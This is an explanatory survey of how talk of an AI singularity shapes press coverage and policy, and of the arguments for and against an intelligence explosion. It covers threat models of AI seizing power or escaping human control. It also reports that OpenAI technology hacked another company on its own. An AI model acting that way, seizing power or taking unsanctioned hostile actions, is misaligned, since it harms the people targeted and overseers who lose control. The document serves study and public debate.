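# Public narratives of an AI singularity and their effect on the press and policymakers

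## What the singularity is and how a story about it can influence people

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines drive technological change too fast for humans to predict or control. In the most common version, people build an artificial intelligence (AI) that can design a better AI, which designs a better one in turn, and soon nobody understands or directs what happens. For decades, mainly mathematicians, science fiction writers and futurists discussed the idea. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, it spread to newspapers, company statements and political speeches. By the summer of 2026, leaders of frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) were saying publicly that the singularity had begun or was close.

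People can study how talk of a singularity affects reporters, investors and governments without settling whether predictions of one are right.

### How the idea formed

The word "singularity" was applied to rapid progress before it was tied to superhuman machines. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", but von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress, without such machines. Alan Turing came closer to the later idea in 1951, when he wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists this passage among the earliest statements of the worry.

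The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Critics also dispute his argument.

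Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, connected the word "singularity" to this mechanism. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 1983 magazine column as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", but the version people still cite is an essay he wrote for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. That essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of "the human era" shortly after. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and he based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. A forecast of when AI will reach a given level is now called a timeline.

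Vinge called the event a singularity because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments even faster would be roughly as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals, and human forecasts would stop working at that point. If he was wrong, Vinge wrote, people would see hardware improvement level off in the early 2000s and very powerful computers that never "wake up".

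The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, which put the date at 2045. Kurzweil argued that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so progress compounds. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Welcome to the singularity* that Kurzweil expected humans to merge with computers and escape the limits of their bodies, whereas in Vinge's version humans were left behind or worse.

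Then in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which turned the idea into an argument about risk. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's reasoning, Bostrom argued that a sufficiently capable machine could bring the earth's resources, including people, under its control. He also argued that a machine's abilities would not determine its goals, so great intelligence would not guarantee good ones (the "orthogonality thesis"). Machines with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things as means to those goals, such as resources and their own survival ("instrumental convergence"). Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. In the debate since then, "existential risk" has come to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control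 over the future.

### Five notions that news stories merge

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that writers had "mashed up" three separate theses into "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from advanced AI. He was more annoyed by the reader of a blog post about a newspaper article who learned none of the three theses and invented a fourth, the singularity as apocalypse. The passage survives in a repost on Pearltrees.

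Some press coverage still mixes different claims about AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined the singularity as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution and called this the opening of an "intelligence explosion". In the same few paragraphs, it reported that artificial general intelligence was within reach and that Elon Musk considered AI "already superhuman at many things". Some of these claims could be true even if others are false.

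Suppose a model does most intellectual work about as well as a competent person and is better at mathematics than any living mathematician. Suppose also that it doesn't speed up AI research, because that research is limited by chips and by long training runs that better mathematics can't shorten.

| Notion | Meaning | Does the model qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks; definitions vary | Yes |
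| Superintelligence | AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task | No, only in mathematics |
| Recursive self-improvement (RSI) | AI systems doing the work of designing and training their successors, generation after generation | No |
| Intelligence explosion | AI improves AI, and each improvement speeds up the next | No |
| Singularity | Machine-driven change too fast for humans to predict or control | Not in general, though mathematicians might feel otherwise |

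Something close to this example has already happened. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers that an unreleased model had written on more than 370 open problems. Kahn offers them as a hint of the "runaway scientific progress" that would mark a singularity. The papers are strong evidence about progress in mathematics, but finding out whether AI research has sped up requires measuring it directly.

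AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, while self-improvement and explosion are ways of getting from one to the other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the levels from the ways of reaching them in a small mathematical model. It measures capability on a scale where 1 is the effective frontier of what AI can reach, AGI is 0.5 and superintelligence is 0.8. Without self-improvement, AGI arrives at time 1/*r* and superintelligence at 4/*r*, where *r* sets the pace of ordinary progress. If AGI takes ten years, superintelligence takes forty. The positions on the scale are illustrative, not a forecast, but in the model superintelligence can arrive without an explosion, and self-improvement would shorten the thirty years between AGI and superintelligence.

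*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state. It also repeats a distinction from Yudkowsky that news stories rarely draw: a system that gets better at its tasks has improved, but the improvement is recursive only if the system also gets better at improving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the improving system to be a whole research organisation of humans, AI agents and computers, not just a single program rewriting its own code. It adds that AI doing a growing share of the work in such an organisation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says an "explosive" passage to superintelligence becomes more likely when systems can improve themselves fully autonomously across a wide range of abilities. It defines superintelligence,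 as the blogger sensemaker summarises it in *After AGI*, as outperforming large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in almost every field.

Loose use of these terms can make it look as if something new has happened. In August 2026, Axios wrote that the industry had yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement, by which it meant AI repeatedly helping to build stronger successors with minimal human guidance. In November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in Google DeepMind's gains, but described it as AI helping scientists design, train and debug new systems. Someone who read both articles could easily conclude that the labs had crossed a threshold in the autumn. The labs may have moved closer to one, but the two articles use the phrase for different things.

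"Singularity" is the term used most loosely. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind closed the company's 2026 developer conference by saying humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity, then told Semafor that in his interpretation the word "means the era that we're in". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year, and credited Vinge with defining it as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace humans struggle to follow. Vinge's essay described something stronger, a point where "our models must be discarded". The present does not obviously meet that definition, since executives can still predict enough to publish product schedules.

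### Two endings, and a risk that needs no explosion

Good's paper contains both the hopeful and the catastrophic version of the story. Its abstract opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The more famous passage ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. According to a Gizmodo article, discussions of AI and the singularity rarely omit that passage. Vinge quoted it at length without the sentence about survival, so his readers learned that Good foresaw runaway machine intelligence but not that he thought humanity needed the machine.

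Vinge wavered between imagining a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and fearing human extinction, which he thought was possible and perhaps not the most frightening outcome. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast in July 2026 that the singularity would be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". The hopeful and frightening versions of the story are mostly the same. In both, machines improve quickly and nobody can stop them. Vinge argued that even governments in deadly fear of the outcome would continue developing the technology, because any that stopped would give others the advantage.

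The catastrophic ending does not depend on an intelligence explosion, though. Bostrom's claims about goals and resources, if true, apply equally to a superintelligence that took forty years to build. Speed leaves less time to notice and correct a mistake, but the danger comes from the combination of great ability and bad goals. A catastrophe might not even require superintelligence. Governments and firms afraid of falling behind their rivals might hand decisions to ordinary AI systems, a few at a time, until they could no longer take them back. Vinge's point about competition is enough to motivate that worry. Doubting that an explosion is likely therefore does not answer the case for existential risk, and people who do expect one may, like Kurzweil, look forward to it.

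### Narrative, framing and agenda-setting

A narrative is a story with a cause, a direction and an expected ending that people use to interpret separate events. In the singularity narrative the cause is machines that improve machines, the direction is acceleration, and the ending is abundance or ruin. With it in hand a reporter can treat unrelated items as episodes of one development. The August article by Axios did this with a reshuffle at Google, in which Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab and several senior researchers left for a start-up. It called the upheaval the "clearest institutional evidence yet" that AI's builders saw something extraordinary coming. (It also carried a "reality check": even a rapid explosion inside the labs could take far longer to change daily life.)

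Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects and some solutions stand out over others. Three news outlets framed Altman's podcast remark differently, as a story about safety, history or commerce. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted beneath the headline that he had spoken days after OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own. Axios presented the remark as one of several signs of a historic transition, and Kahn, writing for the business magazine Fortune, went on to discuss company formation and revenue. Framing can also hide the fact that people have to choose what counts as right. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that the press treats the ethics of AI as a matter of predicting what technology will bring, as though everyone already knew what would be right and only had to work out how to achieve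 it.

Agenda-setting is the influence of media coverage on which issues the public and politicians treat as important. It can affect even people who don't believe the coverage. For example, a minister who thinks the singularity is nonsense may still spend time on it because journalists keep asking about it. Some critics argue that, because time is limited, talk of future AI catastrophe draws concern away from the harms AI causes now, such as surveillance and discrimination. Experiments can test this claim, called the distraction hypothesis, because it is about how audiences behave.

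Scholars who study these effects often use the concept of "sociotechnical imaginaries" from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology. These are "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe technology can deliver. According to this idea, such visions determine which policies look reasonable, and so which ones get money and laws. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies the concept to three texts: a warning of extinction from Yudkowsky's institute, a manifesto for faster technology by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. It compares the future each text describes, who wins and loses in that future, the place of science, and how much say people have. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that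 all three camps tend to narrow the debate by treating the course of AI, or its harms, as fixed in advance.

That is a good way to find out what a text encourages its readers to assume, but it cannot show whether any of them did, and three manifestos are a small sample. Oldenburg and Papyshev are careful to write only of a "potential" to enter policymaking. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), whose *AI going rogue?* reviews 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, go further, stating that the catastrophe narrative is already "materializing in policy decisions". Their examples, which include a speech and a Californian safety bill that the governor rejected, support a weaker claim. Bareis and colleagues also credit Andreessen's circle with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although Oldenburg and Papyshev chose him to represent the opposite camp.

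### Four things a story can change

A story about the singularity can change how much attention people pay to AI, the words they use to discuss it, how fast they think it will advance, or the decisions they make. Each change requires a different kind of evidence, so it helps to identify which occurred in a given case.

Attention is the easiest to observe, since anyone can count articles, searches or questions in a hearing. Vocabulary leaves the clearest trail, because an unusual phrase points back to its origin. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke to the European Parliament in September 2023 about the "risk of extinction from AI", she was repeating the words of a public statement from that spring. But words can travel a long way without their meaning. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, cites a German report which found that public offices often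 described projects as AI when they ran on conventional software. (Rehak's low estimate of what AI can do has dated badly; his point about labels has not.)

Surveys can measure beliefs about how fast AI will advance. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Pollsters can repeat such a question to see whether the answer changes, but a change may be due to a story or to better machines. An experiment can separate these causes by showing the story to some people, chosen at random, and withholding it from others. Beliefs can also shift because of hype, which here means claims that go beyond the evidence offered for them, even if they later prove true.

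Decisions are the most important effect a story can have and the hardest to attribute to it. In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity" and that the company had been "operating on that basis". This suggests that the idea influenced Stripe's decisions, but executives who saw the company's business figures might have changed their plans in the same way without having heard of the singularity. Stripe had told Fortune that, from January on, it saw incorporations through its service for new companies more than double, sign-ups rise 50% on the year before, and the median new customer earn 50% more than its counterpart a year earlier.

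The same difficulty arises with governments, where more is at stake. An official who tightened the rules in August 2026 could have been influenced by Altman's announcement, by the hack that preceded it, or by a briefing on what the newest models could do, and might have quoted the announcement afterwards because it worked best in a speech. To conclude that the story influenced the official, one would want a record that the official heard it before deciding, gave it as a reason at the time, and did something that the hack alone would not have prompted. Such records are rare, and timing is a poor substitute because the headlines and the laws may have a common cause. Vinge predicted in 1993 that the singularity would loom larger as it approached, "till the notion becomes a commonplace". If he was right, better machines lead to both, and headlines and laws would increase together even if no legislator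 had read a headline.

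## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the objections to it

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few sentences and leaves most of its assumptions unstated. Spelled out for present-day AI, it has four premises:

1. AI can come to do AI research.
2. Better AI does that research better.
3. The gains outrun the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. No other input, such as computing power, holds the gains back.

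If all four premises are true, progress in AI keeps speeding up until one of them stops being true. Older critics mostly attacked the first premise, arguing that no machine could match human intelligence, or doubted that intelligence is a single thing that can grow. More recent critics often grant both points for the sake of argument and focus on the last two premises.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) set out the argument in steps that philosophers could challenge one at a time. He argued first that people will build AI as intelligent as an average human. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it too. He then argued that they will improve that AI until it is more intelligent than any human, because engineers can nearly always improve a program or a learning method once it works. (Human reproduction is his example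 of a method that doesn't improve this way, since better sex does not produce more intelligent children.) Finally, he argued that the improved AI will lead to superintelligence, which he described as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The last step depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, about fifty steps multiply intelligence a hundredfold. Chalmers qualified the whole argument with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones, such as a war or a decision not to try.

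For a long time, the obvious objection to an intelligence explosion was that hardware would improve too slowly, because better chips need new factories and even a very capable AI would have to wait for them to be built. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore considers the case in which hardware doesn't improve at all. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks whether AI systems could become much more capable just by finding better algorithms, training methods and data for existing chips. It calls this a software intelligence explosion.

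### A simple model

Let *K* be the total research effort put into AI software to date, and let the capability of the software be *K* to the power *r*. Then *r* is the number of times capability doubles when total effort doubles. The model already accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find. At *r* = 1, for example, each doubling of capability takes twice as much work as the one before.

Suppose AI does all the research using a fixed stock of hardware, and software twice as capable does twice as much research per month. Doubling total effort from *K* to 2*K* takes another *K* of effort. The AI works at a rate proportional to *K* to the power *r*, so this takes time proportional to *K* to the power 1 − *r*. Each doubling of *K* therefore takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, that factor is less than one and the doublings get shorter.

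The following figures assume that the first doubling of total effort takes 12 months.

| *r* | First four doublings of total effort (months) | Time until software is 16 times as capable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | About 2 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | About 36 years |

At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into about 41 months. The model therefore predicts infinite capability in the fourth year, which nobody expects. It must fail before then, but it contains no information about when.

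Forethought counts doublings of software capability instead of effort, which changes the numbers but leaves the threshold at 1. If the first doubling of software takes a month and *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. There is no explosion, but because progress starts fast, software still improves thirtyfold in under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with the yearly progress of leading systems around 2025 from software, hardware and spending combined.

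The idea of shrinking doublings is older than the current research on software. Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky published in 1996, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. When machines as intelligent as humans take over that work, their first doubling still takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the two after that take six months and three months. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 on this basis and has since marked the article as obsolete.

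The model omits several things that would slow progress. It treats *r* as constant, although *r* must fall as software approaches whatever limit physics sets. It counts chips only as places to run researchers, although researchers also need chips for experiments. It assumes each improvement takes effect at once, although training a new system can take months, and it omits the waste when many researchers chase the same idea. The model also omits growth in hardware, which would speed progress up. Companies would keep buying hardware, and would probably buy more of it if their software were improving this quickly.

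### Can AI take over all of the research?

The feedback loop in the model closes only when AI does the whole job. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and probably the argument's most thorough critic, explains why in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. The slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole job becomes ten times faster but no faster than that, however good the AI gets. Automating 99% raises the limit to a hundred times. The last few tasks, perhaps deciding which results to trust or which line of work to drop, can therefore matter more than all the others.

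Forethought answers this objection partly by definition. Its argument begins with AI systems that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, so by then no resistant task remains. Before that point, people would move to the tasks AI could not do, and progress would speed up without becoming explosive. This is a fair reply, but it makes the first premise hard to meet. An AI that writes nearly all of a company's code does not meet it if people still have to choose the experiments. According to Forethought, leading systems in early 2025 could beat human experts at some two-hour AI research tasks, but humans did better when both had more time. AI has improved a great deal since, and by 2026 AI companies were publishing their own figures on how much of the work it does.

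If AI meets the premise, the number of new researchers could be enormous, because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Forethought estimated that a company able to train a leading model in 2025 could then use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. It estimated that the number would reach many millions within a few years. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide were working on AI software of any kind. But the first fully capable systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case ten million copies would match only a few thousand experts. Forethought expects better software to shorten that thinking time soon afterwards.

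### Is intelligence one scale?

The proportionality thesis assumes that people can compare the intelligence of different systems. Some critics deny that intelligence is a single property, or that a measure devised for humans applies to machines. Chalmers replied that the argument does not need the concept of intelligence. It needs an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create still better programmers. Improving that ability must also improve others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If both conditions hold, those other abilities explode along with the first.

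The reply works, but it leaves open how closely skill at designing AI is linked to other abilities. A system could become extraordinarily good at designing AI without becoming equally good at diplomacy or war, which is easy to miss when "intelligence" refers to all of these abilities. Chalmers thought a link to the ability to do science was more plausible than a link to the ability to be happy, and he called the extent of such links a substantive open question. He added that a system good at designing AI might not need a particular ability itself if it could build another system that had it.

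Thorstad grants the notion of general intelligence but disputes Chalmers's evidence for proportionality. Chalmers had argued that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example concerns design ability, and nobody has shown that the difference in that ability was small. The example also comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. One early success cannot establish that returns stay high over many generations of self-improvement. Thorstad is clearly right on this point, and later defenders of the argument have looked for better data.

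Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. But the result depends on the units. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points of lead multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had already conceded in 2010 that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds, someone can construct another,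 perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

Forethought avoids much of this problem by measuring output. It defines a "doubling" of software as an improvement that adds as much to the AI's total cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency, which would let the same chips run twice as many copies. This is a sensible unit for a model of research, but a poor guide to what the resulting machines could do outside the laboratory.

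### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Most of the present disagreement is about the third premise. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and later catches take longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields per acre dropped by 15%. Replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty, which lies in the problems themselves.

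His most telling example is computer chips. Their capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind this growth fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the pace only by using far more labour and capital.

The same example can support the other side, because an explosion depends on how much output a given increase in effort produces. An eighteenfold increase in effort is a little over four doublings. Over those 43 years chips doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort, which corresponds to an *r* of about 5. Forethought cites an estimate of about 7 for computing hardware historically, and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though it suspects both are somewhat high. Ideas about chips did get harder to find, but if chips had been able to do their own research at the same rate of return, progress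 would still have accelerated.

The figures for software are lower and less certain. Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. A program is more efficient if it needs less computing power to reach a fixed level of performance. Forethought estimated from several studies that the efficiency of language models was doubling about every six months in early 2025. Most of the following estimates come from Epoch, an institute that tracks trends in AI.

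| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general (Forethought's rough calculation) | 4 |

Forethought gives the most weight to computer vision because it is the field closest to the leading edge of AI. Epoch's 5th-to-95th percentile range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4, which allows for either a fizzle or an explosion. That range is probably too narrow, because Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, whose average ability may have changed over the period. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing a 28% yearly improvement by an estimated 7% yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer scientists, and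 Forethought advises treating it with particular caution.

From these numbers, Forethought arrives at a best guess of 1 to 4 for *r* across AI software as a whole. It raises the estimates because efficiency figures miss new abilities, and because separate kinds of improvement, such as better training and faster running, multiply each other. Each correction might double *r*. Both are reasonable, but they are judgements, and either is large enough to change the forecast from progress that slows down to an intelligence explosion.

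Thorstad's deeper objection is that the growth may not last. Even if *r* is above 1 today, an explosion of the kind Bostrom described needs growth to continue across several orders of magnitude, and rapid growth often stops. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a model published in 1960 projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad also works through the growth implied by Bostrom's own model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. He thinks many of Bostrom's reasons describe ordinary ways to improve software, such as training on more text, and do not show that the gains would be fast and lasting.

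Forethought agrees that *r* must eventually fall to zero, but sees no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability. Humans are only the first species on Earth able to do science, and AI systems that could replace researchers would probably need far more computation in training than a human brain uses in growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. Neither side has measured the distance to the limit. Even a short explosion could matter, however. In the model with *r* = 1.5, software becomes 64 times as capable in the first four doublings of effort, which take 31 months, and those gains would remain even if *r* fell below 1 the next day.

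Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson make a similar argument in *Rebooting the Singularity*, their 2025 reply to the critics. They separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. If they are right, Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence applies most to the strong version.

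### Computing power, experiments and training time

All the estimates of *r* come from years when researchers' computing power was growing. That growth may have made the discoveries possible. It also let researchers try ideas that work only at a new scale, so each increase in hardware brought new, easy discoveries within reach. With fixed hardware, that supply would end, and millions of automated researchers might spend their time waiting for the same machines.

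Suppose experiments are so scarce that doubling the automated workforce raises research output by only 41% instead of 100%. The value of *r* needed for an explosion then rises from 1 to 2. At *r* = 1.5, successive doublings of effort would take 12, 14, 17 and 20 months instead of 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2. The 41% is an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a milder effect. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn about large systems from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant automated labour could design each experiment better and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Some work, such as improving the software around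 a finished model, also needs comparatively little computing power. Still, the objection leads Forethought to lower its best guess for *r* from a range of 1 to 4 to a range of 0.5 to 2.

In the simple model, successive doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months at the bottom of that range. At the top, the infinite series of doublings takes 24 months in total. The published estimates are therefore compatible with both slowing progress and an explosion. Forethought thinks an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene, but says nobody can be confident either way.

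Training time is a separate constraint. A leading system may need several months of training in a large data centre, and if every generation takes that long, progress comes in steps however good the researchers are. Companies could respond by using some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became thirty times more efficient, for instance, they could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger system. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. That holds only if companies can keep shortening the runs and still get enough improvement from each one, which Forethought admits may not be possible.

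### Physical and social delays

New hardware takes longer. Thorstad points to mines, factories, power supplies and chip plants that cost billions of dollars, and to transistors that are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. He doubts that anyone could make all these processes thousands of times more efficient overnight, and a single slow one would hold back the rest. His argument is strong against an explosion that depends on making more or better chips, but it does not apply to one that runs on existing chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats software, chip technology and chip production as three separate feedback loops. The software loop could accelerate first and then reach its own limits while new factories were still being built.

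This distinction matters to governments because most proposals for regulating advanced AI rely on hardware. Officials can count chips and require safety tests for any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In a software explosion, the same chips would support far more capable systems within months, so a threshold that looked prudent when legislators wrote it would soon miss dangerous ones. Forethought suggests that companies also report the pace of their software progress to trusted outsiders and agree not to exceed some rate, for example five times the recent pace, without extra safeguards.

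People might also decide to stop. Chalmers thought that if a singularity did not happen, the most likely reason would be a lack of motivation or active prevention. But when he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about this, the consensus was that the American government would not step in, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to reach a singularity first. Forethought imagines governments putting up barriers when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as they tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Progress might then stay roughly exponential, which would otherwise require *r* to be exactly 1.

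Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasters for leaving out how society reacts to technology. He cites a model of self-improving AI that assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources, and calls this assumption highly unlikely. People organise against technologies, others organise to defend them, and countries adopt them at different speeds. Jedlička adds that the expectation of a singularity could itself disrupt society before any machine did, an effect he calls a "social singularity". His evidence is mainly historical analogies, which cannot show how long a delay would last. Slow public adoption would not stop a software explosion, since a company could run the whole self-improvement loop inside its own data centres, and stopping it would require interrupting the research there.

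### No date and no verdict

The four premises don't determine when the first doubling begins. The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up after AI takes over the research, and it could be well above 1 even if AI doesn't take over the research for another fifty years. Chalmers allowed "centuries" for human-level AI to arrive. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but his argument would be no weaker if it came sooner. A scenario that names dates, such as *AI 2027* (2025), also has to forecast when AI will be able to do the research. According to Forethought, though, an explosion is more likely the sooner full automation comes, because *r* will have had less time to fall.

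The argument also leaves open whether the outcome would be good. Chalmers mentioned both an end to disease and poverty and the destruction of all sentient life as possibilities, and declined to say which was more likely. The argument that powerful machines will cause a catastrophe needs further premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a well-known version of it by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith claims that people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He also claims that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, that some of the unsafe ones will seek power over humans, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost control altogether, and that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts the argument for an explosion can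 still reject any of these last four claims.

Thorstad focuses on the step from finding power useful to seizing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Anyone arguing that AI will cause catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack such scruples to an extreme degree. As part of his case, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to give people tumours for research. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer about what it would do may not match what it or a more capable successor does.

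Hopeful versions of the story also need an extra premise, that the superintelligent systems share human values. Chalmers thought that systems that did could presumably make the world accord with those values. Whether they would share them depends on how people design and train the systems, not on the value of *r*.

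## The 2023 open letters, the press and the first AI safety summit

Two statements put fear of advanced AI on front pages in 2023. One asked companies to stop training larger models for six months, and the other was a single sentence. Neither mentioned a singularity or machines that improve themselves. Yet by the autumn the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had spoken of "superintelligent" AI and invited governments to a summit on AI safety.

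### The pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It now lists 31,810 signatures.

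The institute argued for a pause mainly because of competition between the labs, which it said were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. It asked whether to let machines spread propaganda, whether to automate away every job, and whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The word "eventually" is the only hint of when such minds might arrive. The letter contains no account of how they would come about, though it cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which does. The proposed remedies included new regulators, audits, liability for harm and watermarks on synthetic media, all of which would make sense even if AI never improved itself.

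The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) came closer to a forecast. The institute assumed that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many people had expected, but admitted that it might be wrong.

Many signers did not believe everything in the letter. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, sent 143 emails to early signers, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with "almost every line" of the letter, and another signer had not read it all. The respondents signed because they wanted to slow the AI race, give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, or make regulators and the public pay attention.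 The sample is very small, and signers who answered the students may differ from those who didn't, but the responses show that some people signed without endorsing the whole text.

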